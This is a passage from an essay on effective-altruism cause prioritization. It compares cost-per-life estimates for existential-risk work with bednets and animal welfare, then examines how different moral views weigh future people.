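The first row of the table shows what some donors would be willing to pay, as one commenter pointed out, and is not an estimate of results. It comes from a forum member who writes as Linch, who had proposed a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for every 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. Such a reduction saves 800,000 present lives, so the fund would pay $125 to $1,250 for each. This doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk at that price, just as GiveWell would not make bednets cheaper by announcing that it wanted to save lives for $500. The commenter also suspected that the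 price already took future lives into account. Linch replied that the figures could still be about right for present lives, though the true cost would be somewhat higher, because some of the projects he favored would help survivors rebuild and would not prevent most of the deaths.

Linch also said that much of his sense of the numbers "grew out of an afternoon of relatively clear thinking". By contrast, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) reports more than 70,000 hours of research a year behind its recommendations. Its latest averages, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, are $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 for bednets. Lifland's $4,500 is still close to these averages after three years, but none of his figures for existential risk has had a comparable check. In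 September 2025 donors were still asking, in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, why nobody publishes such estimates for AI safety charities. Commenters mentioned some evaluations that the researcher Nuño Sempere made in 2021, and a service that advises people who give more than $100,000 a year.

The difference in quality matters because of the optimizer's curse. When we compare many rough estimates and pick the best, we tend to pick one whose errors made it look better than it is. An estimate of $375 that could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction should therefore influence us less than an estimate of $5,500 that might be off by a factor of two.

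### The present generation gets older

Pablo Stafforini pointed out an error in the existential-risk rows. The AI, biological and nuclear figures are based on the risk over a whole century, but they count everyone who would die in the catastrophe as someone alive today. Over that century, people now alive will gradually die and others will replace them, and those who remain will be older, with fewer years left to lose.

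A simple model gives a rough idea of the size of the correction. Suppose that there are equal numbers of people at every age up to 80, that everyone dies at 80, and that the catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century. Then on average 40% of the people alive today would still be alive when it struck, and people alive today would lose about 27% as many years of life as they would if it struck now. The cost per year of life in Lifland's AI row rises from about $9 to $35, and in his biological row from $25 to $94. If a child saved by a bednet lives another 60 years, bednets cost about $92 per year of life. So the correction removes the biological work's advantage over bednets, and leaves AI work about 2.6 times as cost-effective as bednets.

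Gregory Lewis had earlier estimated, also counting only benefits to people alive today, that reducing existential risk costs roughly $10,000 per year of life saved. He thought that was still a good buy, though probably not the best one.

The size of Stafforini's correction depends on when the risk occurs. If the whole risk falls within the next ten years, as some people believe of AI, the same model lowers the estimate of years lost by only 12%. An early date therefore strengthens the present-focused case, an effect missing from the rows based on a century.

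An early catastrophe would also kill some of the children whom bednets had saved. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* raises this point, and one suggestion there is to add the risk to the discount rate. A 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years is about 1% a year. If that risk continued for the 60 years of a saved child's life, it would remove about a quarter of the expected benefit. The correction can't be much larger than the risk, so it hardly changes the ranking unless someone thinks catastrophe is close to certain.

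### The first billion and the next dollar

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought Lifland had missed the most important consideration. The table gives roughly what the first few billion dollars might achieve, but a donor can only add to what others are already giving. Todd guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, and maybe hundreds, over the next few decades. He thought another dollar would then achieve 10 to 100 times less than a dollar from the first billion. Lifland's $375 would become $3,750 to $37,500, and a strict neartermist could easily prefer bednets.

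One common model of diminishing returns gives exactly that range. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, the effect of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. A dollar given after the first $10 billion does a tenth as much as one given after the first $1 billion, and a dollar given after the first $100 billion does a hundredth as much. One of the commenters had used this model to estimate, in published work, that AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but those estimates covered only the first $3 billion or so of spending.

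In a newsletter the previous autumn, Todd calculated that anyone who could reduce existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. He thought the first point might cost $10 billion, which would be about 20 times more cost-effective than those charities, but the next might cost over $100 billion. With eight billion people and a cost of $5,500 per life saved by bednets, the break-even price is now $440 billion.

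Lifland doubted that later money would do less good than early money. In a young field such as AI safety, researchers may not yet know which projects are the easy ones, and he wasn't sure that past work, apart from recruiting people to the field, had done more good than harm. If the early money was spent on things that didn't help, later money might do better. That would answer Todd's worry about the next dollar, but it would also cast doubt on Lifland's own $375 figure.

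Global health also has diminishing returns, but they seem to fall much less steeply. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered only grants that it estimated to be at least 8 times as good as a fixed benchmark, while the average dollar it granted was about 16 times as good. The last dollar therefore did about half as much good as the average one, which is a much smaller drop than tenfold or hundredfold. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects its 2026 support for GiveWell to bring the value of GiveWell's last dollar roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own minimum standard for grants.

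A funder who reasons this way doesn't have to put one cause first. It funds AI safety until saving one more present life costs as much there as through bednets, and then switches to bednets. Suppose saving the next life through AI safety costs $375 once the world has spent $3 billion on it, and each doubling of that spending removes the same amount of risk. The cost reaches the bednet figure of $5,500 when total spending is $44 billion. If the starting cost is ten times higher, it reaches that figure at $4.4 billion.

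Todd put total yearly spending on the top existential-risk priorities at under $300 million in 2021. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes a more recent estimate by MacAskill that the good opportunities available now come to "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year", but argues that donors can usefully spend more, for example on American elections. At $400 million a year, the world would take about a century to reach $44 billion. *$1 billion is not enough* (2026) calls on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, to give tens of billions every year, which would reach that total in a year or two. One participant in the discussion admitted that there is no ready-made way to give away $25 billion even fairly well, though he said that $2 or $3 billion could go to meeting the full needs of GiveWell and of GiveDirectly,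 a charity that gives cash to poor people. So whether existential risk should still come first for a present-focused donor who gives a few thousand dollars depends heavily on what a few very rich funders do next.

### The price of a percentage point

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander quickly compared reducing existential risk with buying bednets. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, since just over seven billion people were then alive. GiveWell's charities would save that many for about $30 million. A short-termist with $30 million should therefore give it to those charities if spending it on existential risk would reduce the risk by less than one in a million, while a longtermist might still prefer to spend it on existential risk. Alexander set this case aside because nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities,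 and because $30 million would probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

Lifland accepted neither reason. He argued that we have to act on our best guess about a one-in-a-million effect even though we can't measure it, and that plenty of actions must have effects that small, such as a day's work by an average AI safety researcher. He also noted that $30 million for one in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points. Linch's fund was prepared to pay up to $1 billion for that. So even the people keenest to buy risk reduction, who cared about future generations, set a limit only three times better than the rate at which a short-termist would switch to bednets. The estimates are so rough that a factor of three is well within the error. Alexander's claim that donors can "probably" do much better may be true, but that is what is in dispute.

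Thornley revived the question in autumn 2025, in a comment on the forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. The post argued that longtermism is not a crux for work on existential risk, and Thornley replied that it is. On the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, reducing existential risk saves a present life for about $9,000. The same money would save about two people from malaria, or relieve the suffering of about 12.6 million shrimp.

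He didn't show the calculation, but the inputs in Shulman and Thornley give the same answer. A package costing $400 billion that reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points saves 45 million of nine billion people, at about $8,900 each. (The earlier figure of $16,000 for this package counted only five billion deaths. The lower figure assumes that everyone dies.)

Another commenter replied that this "seems clearly wrong". Suppose that reducing existential risk by 1% took an AI safety program as large as the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in today's money. One percent of eight billion is 80 million lives, so saving each life would cost $325, far less than it does through any charity GiveWell recommends.

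Neither Thornley nor the commenter counted future people, and they agreed about what a present life is worth. They differed only in how much risk a dollar removes. Thornley's figures imply that reducing the risk by one percentage point costs $800 billion, while the commenter assumed $26 billion. The table shows the estimates so far as a cost per percentage point. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, so each point is worth 80 million lives, and some costs per life differ slightly from those above.

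| Estimate | Price of one percentage point | Cost per present life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd, for the first point | $10 billion | $125 |
| The reply to Thornley | $26 billion | $325 |
| Lifland, AI | $30 billion | $375 |
| Lifland, biological risk | $80 billion | $1,000 |
| Todd, for the next point | over $100 billion | over $1,250 |
| Alexander's even trade with bednets, 2022 | $300 billion | $3,750 |
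| Even trade with bednets at GiveWell's 2025 figure | $440 billion | $5,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate | $800 billion | $10,000 |
| Published estimate for biological risk | $8.3 trillion | $104,167 |

The $26 billion is no better supported than the $800 billion. The Manhattan Project shows what a large scientific program costs, but not what one would achieve against AI risk. Thornley's price is an average over a package that goes mostly to pandemic measures, so it is weak evidence about AI safety alone. The $10 billion for AI would be as cost-effective as bednets if it reduced risk by about 0.023 percentage points, or 1/46 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade. That is about 15 times the reduction needed to pass the US government's test, but it isn't obviously out of reach.

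When the post's author objected that the estimated risk reduction behind the $9,000 was "pretty vibes-based", Thornley agreed. He said that every such calculation has to be a little like that, since there is hardly any evidence on how much an intervention reduces existential risk. The published guesses support his point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a researcher's contribution in millionths of the total probability of doom, and one commenter there uses a figure of 31 for the median researcher's whole career. That is equivalent to 248,000 present lives, or $40 per life if the career costs $10 million. It would also mean that a thousand ordinary researchers could remove three percentage points of risk, which is very hard to believe. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, studied a project to increase food production quickly after a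 nuclear war. She estimated that removing 0.01 percentage points of risk would cost about $260 million, with a 70% confidence interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

Even a cautious present-focused donor may have reason to choose existential risk reduction over bednets. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 90% chance that reducing the risk by one percentage point costs $800 billion, as Thornley's figures imply, and a 10% chance that it costs $26 billion. The expected benefit depends on the average amount of risk a dollar removes, and a dollar removes about 30 times as much in the optimistic case. The result is the same as if one point cost about $200 billion, or $2,500 a life, which is less than half the cost of saving a life with bednets. Even a 3% chance that the optimist is right makes the two about equal. The dispute is probably so hard to end because someone who mostly agrees with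 Thornley about the likely cost can still conclude, from a small doubt, that the commenter is right about where to give.

But this argument only works if the money can't do harm. If there is also a 10% chance that the work increases the risk by as much as the optimist hopes to reduce it, the two possibilities cancel out, and the donor is left with Thornley's price, or a little worse. This is a real possibility for AI, given the doubts about careless safety work in the previous section. A present-focused donor to AI safety therefore needs some confidence that a particular project will not backfire, however large its benefits might be.

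Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants in AI governance at Open Philanthropy, thought that AI risk was substantially less tractable, given the projects available to fund, than the 80,000 Hours estimate behind Lifland's AI row. Existential-risk work might therefore beat bednets only if we value future people, though perhaps it could pass a government's test without that. His opinion deserves more weight than most on the subject because his job was to look for such projects, but it dates from 2022 and concerns the donations available then. In a reply to Thornley, the forum post's author reasonably argued that even if existential-risk work doesn't yet compete with malaria charities, it makes sense for some people to look for projects that would. That argument can justify research or a career even when the case for donations fails.

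Moskovitz also remarked that biological work produces many benefits whether or not it prevents extinction. Covid vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives by one estimate, and they were made possible partly by research on new kinds of vaccine, which is also a defense against engineered pandemics. Suppose that the $250 billion program with the published cost of $104,167 per life also saved ten million people from ordinary pandemics over the century. Its cost per life would fall to about $20,000. Most of the lives saved would then have nothing to do with extinction, and the program would still cost nearly four times as much per life as bednets. Side benefits can make the best parts of the biological work more cost-effective than bednets, but not a program as expensive as this.

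### Counting children and grandchildren

Few people care only about those alive today. In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested a broader and more common view. She valued everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years equally, and gave no value to anyone later. That period runs roughly to the end of our grandchildren's or great-great-grandchildren's lives. She then compared twelve possible outcomes of a $100 million project against existential risk with bednets and with work for animals.

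Each of her scenarios combines four guesses: the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, how much harm it does if it backfires, and how much risk it removes if it works. In one pair of scenarios, a successful project removes between 0.005 and 0.05 percentage points of risk for every billion dollars. Spending $1,000 on the project then buys the equivalent of 88 years of healthy life if an effect has a 55% chance of being good, and 188 years if the chance is 90%, compared with 19 years for the same amount spent on bednets.

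In her three most cautious scenarios, existential-risk work ranged from slightly worse than bednets to almost five times better. She considers differences smaller than tenfold too small to rely on, so she counts all three as roughly equal to bednets. Existential-risk work becomes ten times better once each billion dollars reduces the risk by about 0.015 percentage points, or about $67 billion per point. Among her more optimistic scenarios, the highest result she doesn't call implausible is 44 times the value of bednets.

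Her model can show how counting a few more generations affects the disagreement between Thornley and his critic. At $800 billion a point, existential-risk work would still do slightly worse than in her most pessimistic scenario, where it already does worse than bednets. At $26 billion, it would do about 20 times better than bednets. Concern for one's grandchildren doesn't settle the disagreement, because the choice of price changes the result much more than the choice of whom to count.

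Duffy also asked how the results change for a donor who dislikes risk. Some donors dislike the chance that their money will achieve nothing or make things worse. Even a slight aversion of this kind makes every existential-risk project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects that are very likely to help stay worthwhile, but most of the plausible ones are no longer ten times better than bednets. Existential-risk work looks better for donors who mainly want to avoid terrible outcomes such as extinction, but not by enough to change her main conclusions.

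### Animals

For someone who counts animals, animal welfare is a stronger competitor than bednets. By one common estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, factory farming affects about a trillion animals a year and receives a thousandth of the money that goes to global health. When a problem is so large and neglected, the cheapest improvements may still be available. For example, campaigners can change the lives of a great many hens by persuading one large company to stop buying eggs from caged birds. Thornley's figure of 12.6 million shrimp for $9,000 works out to 1,400 shrimp per dollar.

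To compare these results with human lives, we need to know how much an animal's suffering counts. Rethink Priorities uses a "welfare range", the distance between the best and the worst that an animal can feel, as a fraction of the same distance for a human. In Duffy's model, the range averages 0.29 for a hen and 0.44 for a shrimp, if they are sentient. She gives hens about a 90% chance of being sentient and shrimp about 40%. With these values, spending $1,000 on campaigns against cages does as much good as adding 1,132 years of healthy human life. That is about 59 times as much good as spending the same amount on bednets, and more than any of the existential-risk projects that Duffy thought plausible would do. Spending it on a hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia in the water of shrimp farms would do even more good, equivalent to 1,471 years.

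Duffy then repeated the calculation with much lower values, 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp. The campaigns for hens fall to 73 years, which is still almost four times as good as bednets but about level with the more cautious existential-risk projects. The shrimp project falls to 18.5 years, slightly below bednets. So work for hens beats bednets on both sets of values. Its rank against existential risk depends on the value used for hens, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

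Lifland's $450 may be near the top of the range of plausible costs. It rests on an estimate that animal charities are about ten times as effective as GiveWell's. According to one commenter, that estimate weights animals by their number of neurons, which the commenter thought was about the most pessimistic of the plausible methods. Since chickens respond to their treatment much as humans would, one could argue that their suffering counts about equally, and work against factory farming might then be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk. Another commenter, who gives a chicken twice the weight of a human, had valued animal charities at 10,000 times GiveWell's, but he admitted that most people think this weight is too high.

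Alexander found this kind of comparison beside the point. He said normal people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages will not consult a table of welfare. That is surely right, but most of them would also put their own family's safety before bednets for strangers, and the question here is what should come first for someone who wants to do the most good with a donation or a career. Lifland answered that anyone trying to recruit people to a career in existential risk should give them an argument that works on their own values. For a person who takes animals seriously and does not count the far future, the present-focused argument probably fails against animal welfare, and by a wider margin than it does against bednets.

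Counting animals raises a further difficulty that the comparison with bednets doesn't. Human extinction would end factory farming, and several commenters on Lifland's test noticed that, if the animals' suffering counts, ending it could outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. One commenter on Duffy's model estimated that the suffering of farmed animals is 4.64 times as great as the happiness of all humans. On that estimate, each further year of the world as it is does more harm than good, and preventing extinction has a negative value over the next few decades. The value becomes positive again if animals get less than about a fifth of the weight that the commenter gave them. Duffy's two sets of values for hens differ by a larger factor than that, so her results don't settle whether the value is positive or negative.

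Few people would accept this conclusion, and they have good reasons. On most moral views, no amount of benefit to others can offset the killing of billions of people, and a person's death takes away more than the pleasure they would have felt. Factory farming can also end without anyone dying, and campaigns against it are cheap. But someone who rejects the conclusion on these grounds has stopped adding up present welfare, the method that made the original argument from 80 million expected deaths so simple.

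The same objection applies much more weakly to saving people from malaria, who will also go on to eat meat. The commenter estimated that it reduces the value of GiveWell's charities by about 9%, because people in the countries where those charities work eat few factory-farmed animals. Existential-risk work saves everyone, including those who eat the most, so the objection weakens the case for it far more than the case for bednets.

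Another response is to consider the long-term future. A commenter under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* said that many people in effective altruism expect the near future to contain more suffering than happiness, because of farmed and wild animals, but think the long-term future could be extremely good. These people need some form of longtermism, because without it they would have to regard extinction in their own lifetimes as desirable. For them, unlike for most other people, whether reducing existential risk deserves any support depends on longtermism.

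On a very strict present-focused view, which counts only people and animals alive now, animal welfare no longer competes with reducing existential risk, and there is no doubt about whether extinction would be good or bad. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and companies that give up cages change how they raise the next generation rather than moving the hens they already have. The view would therefore give almost no value to such reforms, and little to ending factory farming in ten years' time. But it would also give no value to preventing malaria in a child who will be born next year, and hardly anyone who gives to bednets thinks that.

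## How much concern for future people is enough, and which moral views supply it?

Most people care about future people to some degree, but would give a stranger born in ten thousand years less weight than a neighbor. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, care about future people as much as present ones, while strict person-affecting theorists often don't care about them at all. Chappell (2024), in *QB*, argues that the most plausible view is somewhere in between. That range is large, and whether existential-risk work takes priority depends on where in it a person's view falls and on which alternatives the work is compared with.

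Take Thornley's estimate that reducing existential risk saves a present life for about $9,000, and Lifland's $4,500 for bednets. Counting only present people, bednets are twice as good. But extinction would also prevent every later life. Let F be the value of all those lives, measured in present generations, so that F = 1 means that the whole future matters as much as the eight billion people now alive. A dollar spent on preventing extinction then does 1 + F times as much good as it does for present people alone. It matches bednets when

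1 + F = $9,000 ÷ $4,500 = 2

So the future needs to count for only as much as the present generation. Against animal welfare at Lifland's $450, the total has to be 20 times the present generation, and F has to be 19. Duffy's main values for hens make campaigns against cages about 59 times as good as bednets, which raises the total to 118. (All of this ignores any good that bednets and animal campaigns do for later generations.)

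The thresholds are only as reliable as the $9,000 figure. If the figure is instead $325, as Thornley's critic proposed, existential-risk work beats both bednets and Lifland's animal charities even when F is zero. If it is $104,167, the published figure for biological risk, the total must be 23 present generations to match bednets.

Even a total of 118 is tiny compared with the future that longtermists expect. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives, or 1.25 million for each person now alive. (They place only about 10<sup>8</sup> of these in the next hundred years, which must be too low, since the world has more births than that every year.) Someone who gives each of those lives a ten-thousandth of the weight of a present life still gets F = 125, which is high enough even for the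 comparison with hens.

### What a discount rate does

Another way to take a middle position is to count future lives for less the later they begin. The world has about 130 million births a year. Suppose that this continues forever, and that each life counts for *r* percent less for every year until it starts. The sum of all future births is then 130 million divided by *r*:

- at 2% a year, 6.5 billion lives, or 0.8 times the present population
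- at 1%, 13 billion, or 1.6 times
- at 0.1%, 130 billion, or 16 times

The table shows the highest discount rate at which existential-risk work still matches each alternative. For people who would rather count everyone equally up to a certain date and nobody after it, the last column shows how many years of births they would have to include.

| Alternative | F needed | Highest discount rate | Years of births, counted in full |
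| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets at $4,500 | 1 | 1.6% | 62 |
| Animal welfare at $450 | 19 | 0.09% | 1,170 |
| Campaigns for hens, Duffy's main values | 117 | 0.014% | 7,200 |

Concern for one's children and grandchildren is enough to favor reducing existential risk over providing bednets. To favor it over improving animal welfare, a person has to give someone born a thousand years from now about two-fifths as much moral weight as someone alive today, which is much closer to what longtermists believe.

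Most philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, one death today outweighs almost 400 million deaths a thousand years from now. Economists have other reasons to discount. One is that future people may be richer, so a dollar helps them less, but this doesn't make their deaths matter less. Another is that there may be no future people, which reduces the expected loss.

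The chance of a short future can matter a great deal. Shulman and Thornley's 17% chance of catastrophe per century is about 0.19% a year. If that risk never fell, and any such catastrophe ended humanity, a person with no preference at all for the present would get F = 8.7, enough to beat bednets but not animal welfare at $450. (The philosopher David Thorstad has developed a general objection to longtermism along these lines.)

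The sum also assumes that the number of births stays constant and that the catastrophe happens today. Small changes in births matter greatly at low discount rates. If births fell by 0.2% a year, F would drop from 16 to 5.4 at a 0.1% discount rate, but would hardly change at 2%. If the catastrophe happens in 35 years, children born in the meantime lose only part of their lives, and at 2% the births after it count for half as much.

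On the other hand, the sum compares whole lives with partly finished ones. A newborn can expect about 70 years, while the average person alive has perhaps half that left, so F would roughly double if we counted years of life. The sum also leaves out space settlement, digital minds, animals, and whether future lives will be good.

### What two advocates said they needed

Todd and Howie Lempel, who worked with him at 80,000 Hours, both named a threshold in comments on Lifland's post, *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*. Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations "at least 10-100x the present". That is far more than F = 1, but he was thinking of the next dollar, which he guessed does 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion. Multiplying Lifland's $375 for AI work by 10 to 100 and dividing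 by his $450 for animals gives a required total of 8 to 83 present generations. This is close to Todd's range, though he didn't derive it this way.

Todd added that none of this requires strong longtermism, since future generations also matter under common-sense ethics and "moderate weight" on longtermism would be enough. Whether it would be enough depends on what "moderate" means. Someone with a 1% discount rate cares a good deal about the future by ordinary standards, but that rate gives only F = 1.6. Reaching even the bottom of Todd's range requires a rate of about 0.16%.

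Lempel had tweeted that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. At the present birth rate, about 16 times as many people as are alive today would be born in that time. In his comment, he preferred to say that he probably wouldn't do the work if the future would contain only about ten times as many beings as are alive today, or be worth only about ten times as much as the present. He had come to doubt the tweet partly because 1,000 years could contain far more people than that if digital minds count.

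His threshold is partly personal, since he was predicting what he would do rather than saying what he ought to do. He found animal welfare and global poverty more motivating, and his experience when he chose his career was more relevant to them, so he needed a strong case to work on existential risk instead. That is a good way to choose a career, but it gives other people no reason to adopt his threshold.

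### If an outcome must be worse for someone

On a person-affecting view, F is zero or close to it, whatever the size of the future. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the classic defense in the 1970s, arguing that we have moral reason to make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral. If humanity ends, the people who would have come later never exist, so their absence is not a loss for anyone. But *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, points out that extinction could still be among the worst things imaginable, because it would cut short the life of every being that matters morally.

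Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made what he believed was the first attempt to put a number on this. He started with 7.6 billion people who would each lose 32.5 years on average if everyone died tomorrow, or 247 billion years of life in all. (He took the world's average age as 38, which is several years too high, so the true loss would be larger.) He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly, and supposed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk:

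- 1% ÷ 100 years = 0.01% risk a year
- 0.01% ÷ 100 = one in a million less risk for $1 billion
- 247 billion years ÷ 1 million = 247,000 years of life
- $1 billion ÷ 247,000 ≈ $4,000 per year of life

Lewis's own model used ranges for the uncertain inputs and gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is misleading because scenarios in which the money achieves almost nothing have enormous costs per year, which pull up the average. In the same model, $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use the $3,000 figure.

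Even this cost is about 33 times the $92 that bednets cost per year of life, though Lewis thought the work was still better value than the next dollar of health spending in rich countries. He also noted that anyone who thinks the risk or the tractability is ten times higher should divide the cost by ten. If AI poses a 10% risk and the same spending removes the same share of it, the cost falls to $300 per year of life. The facts about AI could therefore close most of the gap with bednets for a person-affecting donor, without any change of moral view.

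Whether a moral view supplies enough concern for future people depends largely on which people it counts. A presentist, who counts only those alive now, has no objection to a bomb set to go off in a thousand years. Presentists also have trouble making plans. A commenter on Lifland's post observed that a presentist might see little value in spending four years on a degree in order to donate to children's health afterwards, since many of those children haven't been born yet. By graduation they would have been born, and the same person would think they mattered.

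Other person-affecting views count everyone who will exist whatever we do. On these views the bomb is bad because it kills whoever is alive when it goes off, but the descendants those people would have had still don't count. It is hard to identify the victims, however, because a policy large enough to affect extinction risk also changes when people meet and have children. After a few generations, almost none of the people alive would have existed without the policy. To count the bomb's victims, a defender of the view has to ignore their identities and treat them as whoever fills a place in the future population, which makes it harder to explain why an empty place is no loss at all.

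Miserable lives cause a worse problem. Most people who feel neutral about creating happy people think it is wrong to create someone who will only suffer. But if future lives count only when they are bad, F can only be negative. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, of whom one in a hundred has a life as bad as an ordinary life is good, F is −125, and extinction looks desirable. A person-affecting theorist can reply that good lives may cancel out bad ones without adding value beyond that, which brings F back to zero, but then happy future lives matter after all.

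Animals raise a similar problem even for views that count only present harm. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a forum post, argues that most of the world's welfare belongs to animals and is probably negative on average, so the extinction of all life would be good on person-affecting views. But it adds that humans plausibly make things better for animals overall by reducing the number of wild ones. If so, an extinction that removed only humans would be bad for animals too, the opposite of what the comparison with factory farming suggested.

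Lewis mentions that the benefit to present people could be much larger, because survivors might live extremely long and happy lives. This gives people now alive a reason to hurry AI, if they expect it to cure aging. It does less to favor reducing existential risk over buying bednets, since a child saved from malaria could enjoy the same long life.

### If only the average matters

Average utilitarians judge a world by the average welfare of its inhabitants, so they seem to have little reason to want a huge future. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. Doubling their welfare raises the average to 2, but adding people with a welfare of 1.5, however many, can't raise it above 1.5. An average utilitarian would therefore rather double the welfare of the existing people.

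Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this changes once we include everyone our choice doesn't affect, such as past people, animals and perhaps aliens. If we add a background of 10<sup>15</sup> creatures with zero welfare to the example, doubling the welfare of ten billion people raises the average by about 0.00001. Adding a trillion people at 1.5 raises it by about 0.0015, or 150 times as much. When the background is large enough, each new life raises or lowers the average by an almost fixed amount, so an average utilitarian adds lives together much as a total utilitarian does, but counts a new life as good only if it is better than the average background life.

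If we judge outcomes by average welfare and include animals in the average, preventing extinction could be very important, because most wild and farmed animals probably have less welfare than a happy human. But this result depends on counting animals that died millions of years ago. It is hard to believe that whether humanity should survive depends partly on how happy dinosaurs were, and many philosophers take that as a reason to reject average-welfare views altogether.

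### Contractualism

Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only on their own behalf, and they can't combine their objections, so the theory doesn't add up or average benefits to different people, as the earlier views do. In Scanlon's example, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final, and the only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so we should free him.

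Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this to charity. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.) It first extends the theory to risk. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation, while helping Amy would prevent only half a death. But Amy's claim is fifty times stronger than anyone else's, so a contractualist would probably help her.

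Existential-risk work gives a very large number of people a very small benefit each. Future people have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them will almost certainly never exist. Rethink Priorities notes that a man produces about two trillion sperm and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even one couple has an astronomical number of possible children. Since contractualists don't add claims together, the number of possible future people makes no difference, and concern for them doesn't affect the decision.

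As a rough illustration, suppose that $1 million of bednets protects 350,000 people and saves 180 of them, lowering each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,900. At Lifland's price, $1 million of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 3 million. That saves about 2,700 present lives in expectation, 15 times as many as the nets. But each person's claim to the AI safety work is about 1,500 times weaker than a claim to the nets, so comparing individual claims favors the nets.

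Rethink Priorities concedes that even a contractualist would favor AI work over bednets if the risk to people now alive were high enough and we could reduce it by enough, but it doubts that most people hold such estimates. The verdict also depends on how much money is being spent. If governments together spent $30 billion on reducing AI risk at the same price, everyone's risk would fall by a percentage point, about 20 times what a net does for one person. Extra spending on AI safety further lowers each person's risk, whereas extra spending on nets mostly extends protection to more people. A contractualist might therefore tell a small donor to buy nets and a government to fund AI safety, even if both agree on the facts.

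The philosopher Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that even if future people have the same kinds of complaint as present people, this doesn't save the longtermist argument. She imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a man called Arthur who already has it. We can protect the group or cure Arthur, but not both. If each person's risk is independent, about 5,000 of the group will die without the treatment. The claims of those 5,000 could then justify helping the group, even though we don't know who they are.

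But in catastrophes, either everyone dies or nobody does. An asteroid hits or misses, and there is no outcome in which it kills 5,000 people. We must then discount the claim against death of each of the 100 million by 99.995%, whether we judge by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out, which makes Arthur's claim far stronger.

Curran recognizes that her argument seems to count against ordinary disaster prevention too. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project could protect them, but the money could instead cure one dying man elsewhere. Most people think a government should protect the city, but her argument seems to favor curing the man. She replies that we should judge whole programs of disaster prevention instead of single projects. Natural disasters are common enough that a program against them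 will almost certainly save someone at some point, while we can't reasonably expect this of work against human extinction.

Her reply helps the case for pandemic work more than the case for AI work, since there will be more pandemics, and better vaccines and protective equipment would save lives in many of them. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening. Contractualism also gives a troubling answer if $1 million could either cure one dying patient for certain or buy bednets that would save 180 people from malaria. Each person who gets a net has only a 1 in 1,900 chance of being saved by it, so the patient's claim is about 1,900 times stronger, and a strict contractualist should save the patient and let the 180 die. Contractualists can let many claims outweigh one when the claims are nearly equal, but a 1 in 1,900 chance is not nearly equal to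 certainty. If they let the bednet claims outweigh the patient's anyway, they need some other reason to exclude small cuts in the risk of extinction.

### Rights and the duty not to harm

People who believe in rights often think that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh draws on this distinction in her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. It matters here because the largest risks come from human activity, and a laboratory that releases a deadly virus is harming its victims, not just failing to help them. So someone can believe that companies and governments must not expose people to such dangers, and still reject any duty to fill the galaxy with happy people.

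It is less clear whether extinction would wrong anyone who is not yet alive. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people already have rights against us as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Suppose we ignore climate change for trivial comforts, and a later generation happens to solve the problem before it harms people living two thousand years from now. He thinks we would still have wronged those people, because we ignored their claims when we chose.

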